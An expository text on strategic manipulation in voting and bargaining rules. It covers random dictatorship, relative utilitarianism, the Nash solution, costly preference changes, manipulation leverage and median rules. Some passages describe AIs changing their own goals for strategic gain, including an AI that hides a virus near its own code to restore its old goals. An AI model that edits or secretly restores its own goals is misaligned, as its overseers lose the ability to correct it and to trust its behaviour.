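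Another corollary in Gibbard shows that a strategyproof scheme with at least three options must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never produces a lottery that everybody would gladly exchange for another. The proof constructs a compromise like the one above. In the simplest case, two voters have equal chances of being drawn. Each values their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.8. The draw is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both would prefer the third option.

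These two voters could get the compromise if both really came to rank it first, but neither gains by changing alone. A voter who changes alone gets an even chance of 0.8 or 0, which is worth 0.4. If the other has already changed, keeping one's preferences is worth 0.9, and changing too is worth 0.8. The voters are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by not changing even though both would be better off if both changed. Random dictatorship is modification-proof because it gives no *single* voter a reason to change, and here that property keeps the voters from reaching the compromise.

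The amount of chance is also a problem. If 99 voters out of 100 want the same option, the remaining voter's favourite still wins one time in a hundred, even if everyone else ranks it last. Lederer infers from work by Jean-Pierre Benoît that every strategyproof scheme can elect an option that all voters but one rank last. *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera, 1977) had already shown that a rule that leaves little to chance and satisfies a unanimity condition is either dictatorial or manipulable.

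Lederer reduces the role of chance by protecting the rule only against lying by voters with certain utilities. One proposed rule elects an option outright if all but k voters rank it first, where k is a number fixed in advance, and otherwise uses random dictatorship with equal chances. Voters can't gain by lying if the difference in utility between their first and second options is at least k times the difference between their second and last.

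Suppose k is 1 and there are three voters. The first values a at 1, b at 0.6 and d at 0. Of the other two, one likes b best and the other likes d best. If the first voter is honest, each option has a one-third chance of winning, which is worth about 0.53 to that voter. If the first voter ranks b first instead, b has the support of all voters but one and wins outright, which is worth 0.6. The condition fails because the first voter values a only 0.4 more than b, but values b 0.6 more than d. If b were worth 0.5 or less, the first voter would have nothing to gain.

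When voters' preferences really change, the condition has to hold for their *original* utilities. A voter who satisfies it can't gain from any ballot other than the honest one, so changing preferences can't help, however the voter then votes. Lederer's rule is therefore modification-proof if all voters start with a strong favourite. But Lederer also proves that if voters may be nearly indifferent between their two best options, no strategyproof rule that avoids options that are worse for everyone can be much more decisive than random dictatorship.

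Random dictatorship becomes more complicated when ballots allow ties. One natural extension draws a random order of voters, and each voter in turn narrows down the options that the earlier ones like equally. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, notes that this rule is strategyproof and never picks an option if everybody prefers another. But no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both strategyproof and efficient if efficiency must also hold for comparisons between lotteries.

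### Voters who report how strongly they care

Asking voters how strongly they feel, as well as how they rank the options, doesn't let a strategyproof rule find the compromises that random dictatorship misses. Aanund Hylland proved this in 1980 for rules in which each voter reports a utility for every option, from 0 for the worst to 1 for a single favourite, and the reports determine a lottery. If there are at least three options and a unanimous favourite always wins, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a random dictatorship. Hylland never published the proof, but Dutta, Peters and Sen state the theorem and give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*. Their erratum (2008) replaced a step that John Hegeman had found to be faulty.

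The equivalence holds for utilities as it does for rankings, because a voter can adopt a utility function as well as report one. So random dictatorships are also the only modification-proof rules of this kind.

Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2014) show in *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal* that a strategyproof voting rule can't use intensities if it satisfies a mild continuity condition. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the random-dictatorship result to rules that draw a set of options instead of a single one. However, Dutta and colleagues found that strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship exist if any two options that differ in utility must differ by some minimum amount. As that minimum shrinks towards zero, these rules approach random dictatorship wherever they converge.

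A rule that does use intensities therefore gives some voters a reason to change theirs. The most obvious such rule adds up everybody's utilities and picks the option with the highest sum. Suppose Ann and Bo can choose x, y or z, or do nothing, which is worth 0 to both of them:

| | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's original utilities | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | |
| Bo's original utilities | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | |
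| Sum | 1.3 | 1 | 1.4 | z |
| Sum if Ann triples her utilities | 3.3 | 1 | 3 | x |
| Sum if Ann only lowers z to 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.1 | x |

By tripling her utilities, Ann gets x instead of z, a gain of 0.2 by her original numbers. Bo can respond by multiplying his utilities by seven, which makes y win with 7 points against 6.6 for z and 5.1 for x. Ann can then respond in the same way.

It is unclear what it would mean for Ann *really* to triple her utilities. Her choices between options, and between lotteries over them, would stay the same, so nobody could tell from her behaviour whether she had changed, lied or done neither. A real change makes sense if utilities measure strength of feeling, because Ann could come to care three times as much about everything. But if utilities only describe what she would choose, tripling them changes nothing about her, and the rule depends on an arbitrary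 scale.

The usual remedy is to put everyone's utilities on the same scale. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences lead to a unique rule, which scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. Tripling all of a voter's utilities therefore doesn't change the result. With two options, the rule amounts to majority voting, since every voter who is not indifferent gives 1 to their preferred option and 0 to the other.

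With more options, Ann can still change the spacing between her utilities. In the last row of the table, x stays at 1 and y at 0, but z falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Her utilities still run from 0 to 1, and so do Bo's, because he values doing nothing at 0. The scaling therefore doesn't change the numbers, and x wins by 1.3 to 1.1. Any value below 0.7 for z would have the same effect. Unlike voter 3 in the Borda election, Ann can change the result without reversing any of her preferences, just by liking the compromise z less.

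This weakness is hard to separate from the idea behind the rule. Dhillon and Mertens quote the argument that we can tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by looking at how they compare both with other options. A rule that measures intensity this way has to let voters' preferences about a third option, z, affect the choice between x and y, and a voter who can change how much they like z can exploit that.

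If Ann and Bo both stop caring about anything except their favourites, x and y tie at 1 point each. A coin toss between x and y is worth 0.5 to Ann by her original utilities, less than the 0.8 she would have got from z. Bo gets 0.65, slightly more than the 0.6 from z.

The results can be more orderly when people are dividing goods. Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, studied a game in which several people report utility functions and relative utilitarianism then divides a stock of commodities among them. Each person must report that they prefer more to less and do not like risk. One set of equilibria leads to the divisions that a market would produce if everyone had the same income and bought what they truly liked best, but could not buy more of a good than exists. Sobel also gives conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes, if people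 don't randomise. Strategic reports can therefore still produce a reasonable division, but it is generally not the one that relative utilitarianism prescribes for people's true utilities.

### Two bargaining problems that one lie makes identical

In bargaining, two parties try to agree on a deal, and if they fail, both get a default outcome. A bargaining method takes both parties' utilities for every possible deal and returns a deal or a lottery over deals. Stuart Armstrong's *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) builds on his earlier picture proof that every such method rewards lying in some situation. The proof assumes that the method never picks an outcome when another deal or lottery would be better for one party and at least as good for the other, and that it treats the parties alike when their situations mirror each other.

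The proof compares two situations. In the table, each pair of numbers gives Ann's utility followed by Bo's.

| Deal | First situation | Reported after a lie in either | Second situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If both parties are honest, the assumptions lead to deal 2 in the first situation and deal 5 in the second. In the first situation, Bo could claim that deal 2 is worth only 0.4 to him. In the second, Ann could claim that deal 2 is worth 0.95 to her and deal 4 is worth 0.6. Either lie produces the middle column, so the method has to return the same result in both cases.

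In the middle column, a lottery over deals 1 and 2 can be better for both parties than deals 4 and 5. The only results that leave no room for improvement are deals 1, 2 and 3, lotteries over 1 and 2, and lotteries over 2 and 3. If the result gives deal 1 any chance, it is worth more than 0.95 to Bo in the first situation, so he gains by lying. Otherwise, it is worth at least 0.6 to Ann in the second situation, where she would have got 0.55 by being honest, so she gains by lying.

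For example, a method might equalize the two parties' reported utilities. With the middle column, it would choose deal 1 with probability 11/31 and deal 2 with probability 20/31, so each party would appear to get about 0.61. In the first situation, Bo actually gets about 0.97, while Ann gets 0.61 instead of the 0.95 she would have got if both had been honest.

The argument holds even if Bo does not lie. If he really comes to value deal 2 at 0.4, the middle column is accurate, the method returns the same result, and he is better off as measured by his original utilities.

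Tossing a coin and letting the winner choose the deal avoids the problem, but it can leave both people worse off than necessary. In the first situation, Ann would choose deal 3 and Bo would choose deal 1, so each would expect 0.5 instead of 0.95. This method is random dictatorship, which has the same drawback in voting.

Barzanti and Mastroleo (2013), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, prove a similar theorem for deals that can vary continuously, such as the division of a budget. They show that a party that knows the other's utilities can manipulate any two-party method that leaves no improvement unused. Their definition of a method is broad enough to include the single-text negotiation behind the Camp David Accords. They also show that under some methods, manipulation necessarily leads to a result that is inefficient by the parties' true utilities. This second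 finding doesn't carry over directly to real changes in preferences, because the result is then efficient by the parties' new utilities and can be inefficient only by their original ones.

### Reported attitudes to risk

The best-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the default. Suppose Ann and Bo are dividing one unit of some good. Bo values a share s at s, while Ann is averse to risk and values it at √s. The method then maximises √s × (1 − s), where s is Ann's share, and gives her one third. If she reports valuing s at s, like Bo, she gets half, which raises her true utility from about 0.58 to 0.71. She would also get half if she really became indifferent to risk.

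Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, reports the general result, which goes back to Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian in 1979. If both parties may report that they are averse or indifferent to risk, but not that they like it, then reporting indifference is a dominant strategy for each, and they divide the good equally. Because the strategy is dominant, the result extends easily to parties who really change their preferences. Whatever Bo does, Ann can do no better than to become indifferent to risk.

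With several goods, the parties can also misreport which ones they prefer, and they no longer have dominant strategies. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, describes Sobel's 1981 result for two people and a large class of bargaining methods. If both report linear utilities in equilibrium, the outcome is again that of a market in which each starts with half of every good and trades according to their true tastes.

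Someone who really changes her preferences needs an extra step here, because linear utilities create ties. Suppose Ann and Bo are dividing bread and wine, and both report that a loaf is worth as much as a bottle. All divisions that give each of them the same number of items then look equally good. Kıbrıs's game also lets them say which of the tied divisions they want. If Ann is lying and really loves wine, she will ask for wine. But if she has come to value loaves and bottles equally, she has no reason to ask for either, and may end up with a lot of bread, which is worse by her original preferences. To avoid this, she would have to settle on her request before changing, or keep enough of her old taste to break ties.

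Gómez sees no reason why people who are willing to misreport their utilities would claim only to be averse or indifferent to risk. In a version of the game where they may also claim to like risk, the parties toss a coin for everything if some lottery would beat the available divisions according to their claims. Any efficient division that both truly like at least as much as the coin toss can then be an equilibrium. In the example with one good, Ann's equilibrium share can be anything from a quarter to a half.

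Which of these divisions they end up with may depend on who moves first, since a party that can credibly commit to a claim can choose the division. Ann gets half if she commits first, and Bo gets three quarters if he does. A real change of preferences is one way to commit. Someone who has only reported a liking for risk may want to take the report back if the other party doesn't give in, but someone who has really changed won't.

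### When both parties demand too much

Armstrong claims that under the Nash bargaining solution and two other methods, a liar who knows the other side's utilities can obtain any single *admissible* deal. For Nash's method, a deal is admissible if both parties prefer it to the default. The liar understates the value of every other admissible deal until it seems worse than the default.

Suppose Ann and Bo bargain over x, y and z with their original utilities, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. Nash's method chooses z because it has the highest product of utilities, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with 0.3 for x and 0 for y. If Ann declares that y and z are each worth −2 to her, the method chooses x. A smaller lie might not be enough, because the method can also return lotteries. If she declared only −0.1 for each, it would return a lottery with roughly a one-in-four chance of y.

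Bo can use the same trick to secure z by declaring that x and y are each worth −2 to him. If both players use it, there is no deal or lottery that both claim to want, so they get nothing. Armstrong notes that two sides who lie in this way normally end up with the default, unless one deal is better than all others for both.

Real changes in preferences bring the same gain and the same danger, but the danger is greater. Two liars who fail to reach a deal still both prefer z to nothing, so they can admit that they were exaggerating and try again. If Ann has really come to find z worse than nothing, and Bo feels the same about x, neither wants to reopen the talks on the other's terms. By their original utilities, they have lost 0.8 and 0.6, and they have no obvious way to recover the loss.

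The example in Miller and colleagues is about real changes in preferences from the start. Two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them has a utility function that makes any share below $80 extremely unpleasant, the other will probably accept $20 over nothing. If the first agent were only bluffing about having such a utility function, the other could refuse, and the bluffer would then do better to settle for less than to get nothing.

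If two unchanged agents would split the money evenly, their choice whether to change looks like this, with Ann's share first:

| | Bo stays as he is | Bo comes to insist on $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays as she is | $50, $50 | $20, $80 |
| Ann comes to insist on $80 | $80, $20 | $0, $0 |

Ann and Bo each want to change their preferences if the other does not, and to keep them if the other does. If they decide at the same time and can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each changes with probability 60 percent. Both then change, and so fail to agree, 36 percent of the time, and each can expect only $32, judged by their original interest in money. If one of them can change first and prove it, that person gets $80. But if Ann changes and Bo doesn't find out, he may offer her $50, and she will turn it down.

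## When changing preferences is costly

The derivation assumed that a voter can change its preferences for free. If changing has a price, a rule is modification-proof as long as no change is worth what it costs. To compare gains with costs, let $u_i$ be voter $i$'s original utility function, and let $c_i(\succ_i, \succ'_i)$ be what it costs the voter, in the same units, to replace the ranking $\succ_i$ with $\succ'_i$. The condition is that

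$$u_i(f(\succ'_i, \succ_{-i})) - u_i(f(\succ_i, \succ_{-i})) \le c_i(\succ_i, \succ'_i)$$

for every voter, every change and every combination $\succ_{-i}$ of the other voters' rankings.

In the Borda election, voter 3 valued a at 1, b at 0.6, c at 0.3 and d at 0. It gained 0.4 by moving b to the bottom of its ranking, so it has no reason to make that change if doing so costs at least 0.4. Moving b down only one place produced a tie, which is worth 0.8 if a coin toss settles it, so this smaller change must cost at least 0.2 to deter the voter.

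These costs protect one election, but the condition has to hold for every election. Suppose voters 1 and 2 both rank the options c, a, b, d instead, and ties go to c. If voter 3 keeps its ranking, a and c tie at 7 points and c wins. If voter 3 only swaps c and d, its two lowest options, c drops to 6 points and a wins, which is worth 0.7 to voter 3.

Still, a non-dictatorial rule can be modification-proof if changing preferences costs enough. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 and every change costs at least 1, any voting rule is modification-proof, including the Borda count.

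### What the changed voter does afterwards

Changing preferences may take effort, but much of the cost can come later. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent with new goals will occasionally act in ways that are worse by the standard of its old goals.

If voter 3 adopts the ranking a, c, d, b and later has to choose between b and d for itself, it will take d and lose 0.6 by its original values. A single such choice outweighs the 0.4 it gained in the election. Voter 3 still benefits on average from the change if the chance of facing that choice is below two thirds and it never has to choose between b and c.

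The cost therefore depends on how often the voter faces the reordered options again. If b, c and d are candidates for a post that the voters fill only once, that may never happen. But preferences tend to be connected, so a voter who comes to dislike a candidate by coming to dislike the candidate's policies will act on the dislike of those policies in other choices too.

A changed agent may also change again, and it will judge the next change by its new goals. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. They ally, and each adopts goals that give equal weight to both. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their mixed goals the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The first AI agreed to both changes and ends up working against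 the only thing it originally wanted. It could have prevented this by including in its mixed goals a strong aversion to any further change that would be worse by its original goals.

### How little one vote can gain

In a large election, a single vote rarely changes the outcome, so even a small cost may be enough to deter voters from changing their preferences. *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives* (Carroll, 2013) treats the incentives that voting rules create as a matter of degree, which allows them to be compared with that cost.

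Suppose Cleo, whose original ranking was c, b, a, votes in a plurality election with 10,000 others, each equally likely to vote for a or b. Her favourite has no chance, and ties go to a. Coming to prefer b to c changes the result only if the others split exactly evenly, which has a probability of about 0.8 percent. If b is worth 0.5 more to her than a, her expected gain is 0.004. With a million other voters, it is 0.0004. Equal probabilities are also close to the worst case. If each of the others votes for a with a probability of 51 percent, the chance of an exact tie is about 0.1 percent with 10,000 other voters and practically zero with a million.

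Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this kind of reasoning into a standard for markets and other mechanisms. It weakens strategyproofness in two ways. First, telling the truth may fall slightly short of the best report, as long as the gap becomes arbitrarily small in large enough markets. Second, agents evaluate their options against a probability distribution over what the others will do, rather than against each thing the others might do.

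The second change suits voters who alter their preferences, since they usually have to do so before the other ballots are in. If no voter can expect to gain more than $\varepsilon$, and every change of preference costs at least $\varepsilon$, then no voter who decides by expected utility will change. The protection is weaker against voters who know more. In a committee of three that has discussed the matter at length, voter 3 may know exactly how the others will vote, and can then gain the full 0.4.

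A rule's designer can also shrink the gains from changing preferences by adding chance. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, show that every deterministic voting rule has a randomised approximation that is approximately strategyproof, though they also prove limits on how good such approximations can be. A small cost of changing preferences would then outweigh any remaining incentive to do so.

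All this concerns voters who change one at a time. If a thousand like-minded voters change together, they may well decide the election. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on combining the judgements of people who evaluate an AI model's answers, proposes a limit for such groups. If a fraction $w$ of the population shares a favourite, that favourite should win with a probability of at most $\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2$, however the group reorders its rankings. The two constants add up to 1, and $\gamma_1$ must be positive. If both are one half, a group of 20 percent can give its favourite at most a 60 percent chance of winning. Random dictatorship meets the strictest version, in which the favourite's chance of winning is at most the group's share of the population. The Borda count doesn't meet the limit for any allowed values of the constants.

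### What a lie is worth in honest votes

Utilities are hard to measure, and voters with the same ranking can have mild or intense preferences. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) avoids utilities by measuring the value of a lie in votes. The value is the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed to produce a result at least as good for that voter as their best lie.

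In the Borda election, honest voting gave 8 points to b and 7 to a. Each extra copy of voter 3's honest ballot adds 3 points to a and 2 to b. With one copy they tie at 10, and with two a wins by 13 to 12. So voter 3's lie changes the winner just as two extra honest ballots would, or one if ties go to a.

To define this for a whole rule, let $\succ + k(\succ_i)$ be the profile with $k$ extra copies of voter $i$'s honest ballot. The *manipulation leverage* of a rule, for a given number of voters, is the smallest number such that

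$$f(\succ + k(\succ_i)) \succeq_i f(\succ'_i, \succ_{-i})$$

holds for that $k$ and every larger one, whatever the profile, the voter and the lie. (The symbol $\succeq_i$ means that voter $i$ likes the first outcome at least as much as the second.) The larger values have to be included because extra support can backfire. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, Berker and colleagues give an example in which a few extra copies help the voter, more copies elect the voter's last choice, and still more help again.

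With $n$ voters and $m$ options, their results for some familiar rules are:

| Rule | Manipulation leverage | With 101 voters and 4 options |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 50 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 100 |

Some rules do worse than any of these. If each voter gives one point to each of their top two options, the leverage is infinite, because extra copies add the same number of points to both and can never lift the first above the second.

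The leverage figures also apply to real changes in preferences. Berker and colleagues interpret leverage as an opportunity cost, since a voter could instead spend the effort of manipulating on bringing like-minded people to the polls, or a shareholder could buy more shares. Under the Borda count with four options, a voter has no reason to change its preferences if recruiting two sympathisers would take less effort. Under instant runoff, it might need to recruit a hundred.

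A voter with low leverage can still gain a lot by changing. Voter 3 gains 0.4, and if it can't find two sympathisers, it has to weigh that gain against the cost of changing.

Other voters can recruit too. Berker and colleagues consider a game in which every voter either votes honestly with $k$ extra copies or casts a single dishonest ballot. Under the Borda count, honesty is always a best choice if $k$ is $m - 2$. Under many rules that follow majorities, no $k$ is large enough to guarantee this, even with three voters. Suppose the first voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, the second b, c, a and the third c, a, b. If all are honest, the winner is some voter's last choice. Suppose c wins, which the first voter ranks last. If the first voter dishonestly casts the second voter's ranking instead, there are $k + 2$ ballots for b, c, a and $k + 1$ for c, a, b, so b wins, and the first voter is better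 off despite giving up the extra copies.

Berker and colleagues also prove that, among rules that treat all voters alike and let every option win under some profile, the Borda count has the lowest possible bound on leverage that holds for all electorate sizes. Any such bound is at least $m - 2$. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies only that the leverage of these rules can't be zero when there are three or more options. With ten options, every such rule has cases where changing one's preferences beats having seven more honest votes.

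### Higher stakes and repeated votes

No fixed cost is high enough to deter every voter from changing preferences. Under the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a non-dictatorial rule has some profile at which a voter can replace the winner y with an option x that the voter prefers. The theorem doesn't limit how much better x is, so for any cost, there is a utility function with the same ranking under which the gain from replacing y with x exceeds that cost. A voter with those utilities will change. The same applies in large electorates. Cleo's expected gain among a million voters was 0.0004, but if she cares ten thousand times as much about the result, it is 4.

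The objection is weaker if the cost grows with the stakes. If voter 3 came to care ten times as much about all four options, it would gain 4 from the election instead of 0.4, but it would also lose 6 instead of 0.6 from a later choice of d over b. Such costs fail to deter voters from changing their preferences mainly when one election matters far more than the later decisions in which the new preferences would do harm.

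A single change of preferences can also benefit a voter in many elections. If voter 3 loses 2 by changing and the same election takes place every year, the gains make up for this loss after five years, ignoring the harm in other decisions. But the options may change from year to year, and the new ranking may then harm the voter.

A change in how the voter forms its preferences would be more durable. Suppose it came to detest whichever option is the main rival to its favourite, as some political partisans seem to do. Its honest ballot would then put that rival last every time. Under the Borda count, a voter lying to help its favourite would often do the same, so one change could help the voter for years.

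Some voters may also be able to change their preferences with almost no effort. A person can't simply decide to prefer d to b, and trying might take months. A program could do it in a moment if its goals are stored where it can find and edit them. It would still have the disadvantage of acting on the new goals afterwards, unless it could also change back.

### Going back to the old goals

An agent could arrange in advance for its old goals to return. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that hides a virus near its own code to restore its old utility function after some time. The virus has to work against the AI's will, because by then the AI has new goals and wants to keep them. The AI may suspect that its past self planned something like this, and Miller and colleagues predict that AIs in this position will spend resources guarding against it. In the story that opens their paper, an AI that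 no longer cares only about paperclips searches itself for such a virus. It considers destroying itself to avoid regaining its old goals, but decides that the danger is too small.

Miller and colleagues think this makes changing goals less attractive, because the agent has to spend resources on precautions and others will trust it less if its old goals might come back.

Planned reversion works better in an election. Nobody has to trust the voter after it casts its ballot, so its old goals can return as soon as the polls close. The new preferences then last only a few hours, which prevents most of the harm they could cause later.

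The changed voter may still resist changing back, but the original voter can choose new preferences that give it little reason to. The Borda count uses only rankings, so voter 3 can adopt the order a, c, d, b with very small gaps between c, d and b, for example by valuing a at 1, c at 0.02, d at 0.01 and b at 0. If it then returned to its old preferences, it would lose only 0.01 by these new values each time it chose b over d, but gain 0.6 by its original values. The changed voter would hardly bother to search for a hidden switch. Voter 3 could even include a wish to change back among its new preferences.

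A rule that accounts for intensities makes this harder. In the earlier example with added utilities, Ann had to lower her utility for z from 0.8 to below 0.7 to get x, so the size of the change mattered.

### Rules that allow for some changes

So far the aim has been a rule under which nobody changes their preferences. When changes are costly, a rule can sometimes get the right result *because* some people change. Kephart and Conitzer (2015) formalize this in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*. Each agent has a private type, which it can report for free, and it can report any other type at a cost that depends on both types. The model is about misreporting, but the cost can equally be that of really adopting the reported preferences.

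*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example in which Pam is selling a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten, but she can judge it only by its appearance. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. With dyes and scents, she can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, or rotten produce look fresh for 30.

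If Beth accepts whatever looks fresh or decent, Pam will treat rotten produce and make a profit of 10. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, Pam will treat decent produce and sell it, but she won't treat rotten produce, because that would cost more than the sale is worth. Beth then gets exactly the crates she wants. She can't get this result from any rule that gives Pam no reason to treat her produce.

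The same thing could happen with real preferences. Suppose a society wants to admit applicants who were originally devoted to or interested in its cause, and membership is worth 20 to everybody. If becoming more committed has the same costs as Pam's dyes, the society should admit only the devoted. The interested will then become devoted, and the indifferent won't bother. The society gets the members it wanted, but the rule is not modification-proof, and the interested applicants each pay 10 to get in.

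The revelation principle can therefore fail when changes are costly, and a search confined to modification-proof rules may miss outcomes that other rules could achieve. Kephart worked out exactly when such a search misses nothing, for a single agent with everyone else's reports held fixed. Let $c(P, Q)$ be the agent's cost of changing its original preferences $P$ to $Q$.

If the rule can include payments, the search is safe when

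$$c(P, R) \le c(P, Q) + c(Q, R)$$

for all preferences $P$, $Q$ and $R$, so that a direct change never costs more than a detour. The inequality may fail for some $P$ and $Q$ if no chain of possible changes leads from $Q$ back to $P$. Without payments, as in ordinary voting, the condition is stricter. Whenever an agent with preferences $Q$ can adopt $R$ at all, $c(P, Q)$ must be at least as large as $c(P, R)$.

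If every change is possible at some cost, the condition without payments applies to $Q$ and $R$ in both orders, so changing from $P$ to $Q$ must cost the same as changing from $P$ to $R$. Every change from $P$ must therefore cost the same, whatever its size. Changes made in several steps won't usually meet this requirement. For example, if each swap of two neighbouring options costs the same amount, moving b down two places costs twice as much as moving it down one.

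With payments, gradual change looks more promising. If the cost is effort or money and doesn't depend on who bears it, an agent can always take the cheapest route, so a direct change can't cost more than a detour. Pam's costs violate this inequality because the direct treatment costs 30, while two treatments of 10 each would cost 20. Suppose she can apply those two treatments in sequence, and a sale is worth only 15. Accepting only what looks fresh still works for Beth, but she could now also accept decent-looking produce for 10 less. Pam would then have no reason to treat anything, and she would earn 5 on a decent crate whether or not she dyed it.

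Costs that come from acting on new goals don't behave this way, because the agent judges each step by the preferences it has just before taking it. Suppose an agent originally values a at 1 and b at 0.6, and will later choose between them once. It first comes to value b at 0.99, which costs nothing because it would still choose a. Coming to prefer b then costs only 0.01 by its new values. But by its original values, ending up with b costs 0.4, far more than the two steps combined. The AI that began by wanting only paperclips lost everything in a similar way.

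When the conditions fail, it can be hard even to find out whether any rule would produce the desired results. Kephart and Conitzer considered sixteen versions of this problem, which differ in features such as whether payments are possible and what the costs may be. Eleven are NP-hard, as is finding a successful lie under the single transferable vote.

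## When only some preferences can be reached

A change that a voter cannot make effectively has an infinite cost. The derivation for free changes assumed that voters could start with any ranking and move to any other. These are separate assumptions, so a model can limit the rankings voters start with, the changes they can make, or both.

Let $D$ be the set of rankings that voters may originally hold. The *reachable set* $R(\succ_i)$ contains the rankings that a voter with the original ranking $\succ_i$ is able to adopt. A rule is then modification-proof if

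$$f(\succ'_i, \succ_{-i}) \succ_i f(\succ_i, \succ_{-i})$$

never holds for any $\succ_i$ in $D$, any $\succ'_i$ in $R(\succ_i)$ and any rankings $\succ_{-i}$ that the other voters may end up with.

In research on lying, the usual assumption is that voters hold rankings from $D$ and can report only rankings from $D$. When preferences really change, voters who all start with rankings in $D$ may be able to change to rankings outside it.

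### Single-peaked preferences and the median

Suppose three voters have to place a bus stop along a road. Their preferences are *single-peaked* if each voter has an ideal point and, of any two points on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. The definition leaves open how a voter compares points on opposite sides. Duncan Black introduced such preferences in 1948. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Alcalde–Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz, 2024), he showed that choosing the median of the ideal points is strategyproof.

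With ideal points at 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5. The voter at 9 wants the stop further along, but adopting any other ideal point above 5 leaves the median at 5, and adopting one below 5 moves the median away from 9.

The mean is easy to exploit. It starts at 5.33, but if the voter at 9 adopts an ideal point of 20, the mean becomes (2 + 5 + 20)/3 = 9. If the road runs only from 0 to 10, that voter can go no further than 10, which brings the mean to 5.67. The voter at 2 can then adopt 0, which lowers the mean to 5. This is the middle voter's ideal point, and the other two can't move any further out. The outcome is the same as under the median, except that two of the three voters have adopted extreme views. In general, if all three voters on this road can change their preferences, the outcome will be the median of five numbers: their original ideal points, plus 3⅓ and 6⅔.

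Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that only medians of this kind can be strategyproof. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) gives a version of his result in which a rule for n single-peaked voters that treats them all alike and can choose any point is strategyproof if and only if it picks the median of their ideal points and n − 1 fixed numbers. With three voters and one fixed number at each end of the road, this is the ordinary median. With fixed numbers 3 and 4, the stop in the example would go at 4.

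These rules also resist voters who change their preferences together. To push the median above 5, the voter at 9 would need help from the voter at 5 or the voter at 2, and either of them would be worse off.

### Why the median can tolerate stranger preferences

The median protects against preference changes as long as the voter's *original* preferences are single-peaked, whatever the voter can turn them into. If the other two voters are at 2 and 5, the voter at 9 can bring about any point from 2 to 5, but no other. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a general description of strategyproof rules that goes back to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. For each voter, the other voters' reports fix a menu of outcomes, and the rule picks that voter's favourite from it.

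Suppose the voter at 9 could adopt a ranking that puts 9 first, 2 second and 5 last. This ranking is not single-peaked, but the rule depends only on voters' favourites, so the menu still runs from 2 to 5. Even if the voter then lied about their favourite, the outcome would still come from this menu, and 5 is the best option on it under the voter's original preferences.

Some other rules are strategyproof among single-peaked voters but not once voters can adopt other rankings. Suppose the only available sites are at points 2, 5 and 9, and the rule picks the site that beats each of the others in a majority vote, or 9 if no site does.

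| Voter | Original ranking | Ranking after the third voter's change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 5, 9 |
| Second | 5, 9, 2 | 5, 9, 2 |
| Third | 9, 5, 2 | 9, 2, 5 |
| Winner | 5 | 9 |

With an odd number of single-peaked voters, the median site always beats the others, so the rule never defaults to 9. But after the third voter's change, 2 beats 5, 5 beats 9, and 9 beats 2. No site beats both of the others, so the rule defaults to 9, the third voter's original favourite.

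### The next vote

Voters carry their changed preferences into later decisions. Suppose the same three voters later have to place a second bus stop at one of the same sites, this time using the median. The third voter now ranks the sites 9, 2, 5. If it keeps that ranking, the median is 5, now its last choice. If it changes again so that it likes 2 best, the median is 2. Judged by its original ranking, the voter has then got its first choice for one stop and its last choice for the other. Without either change, it would have got 5 both times.

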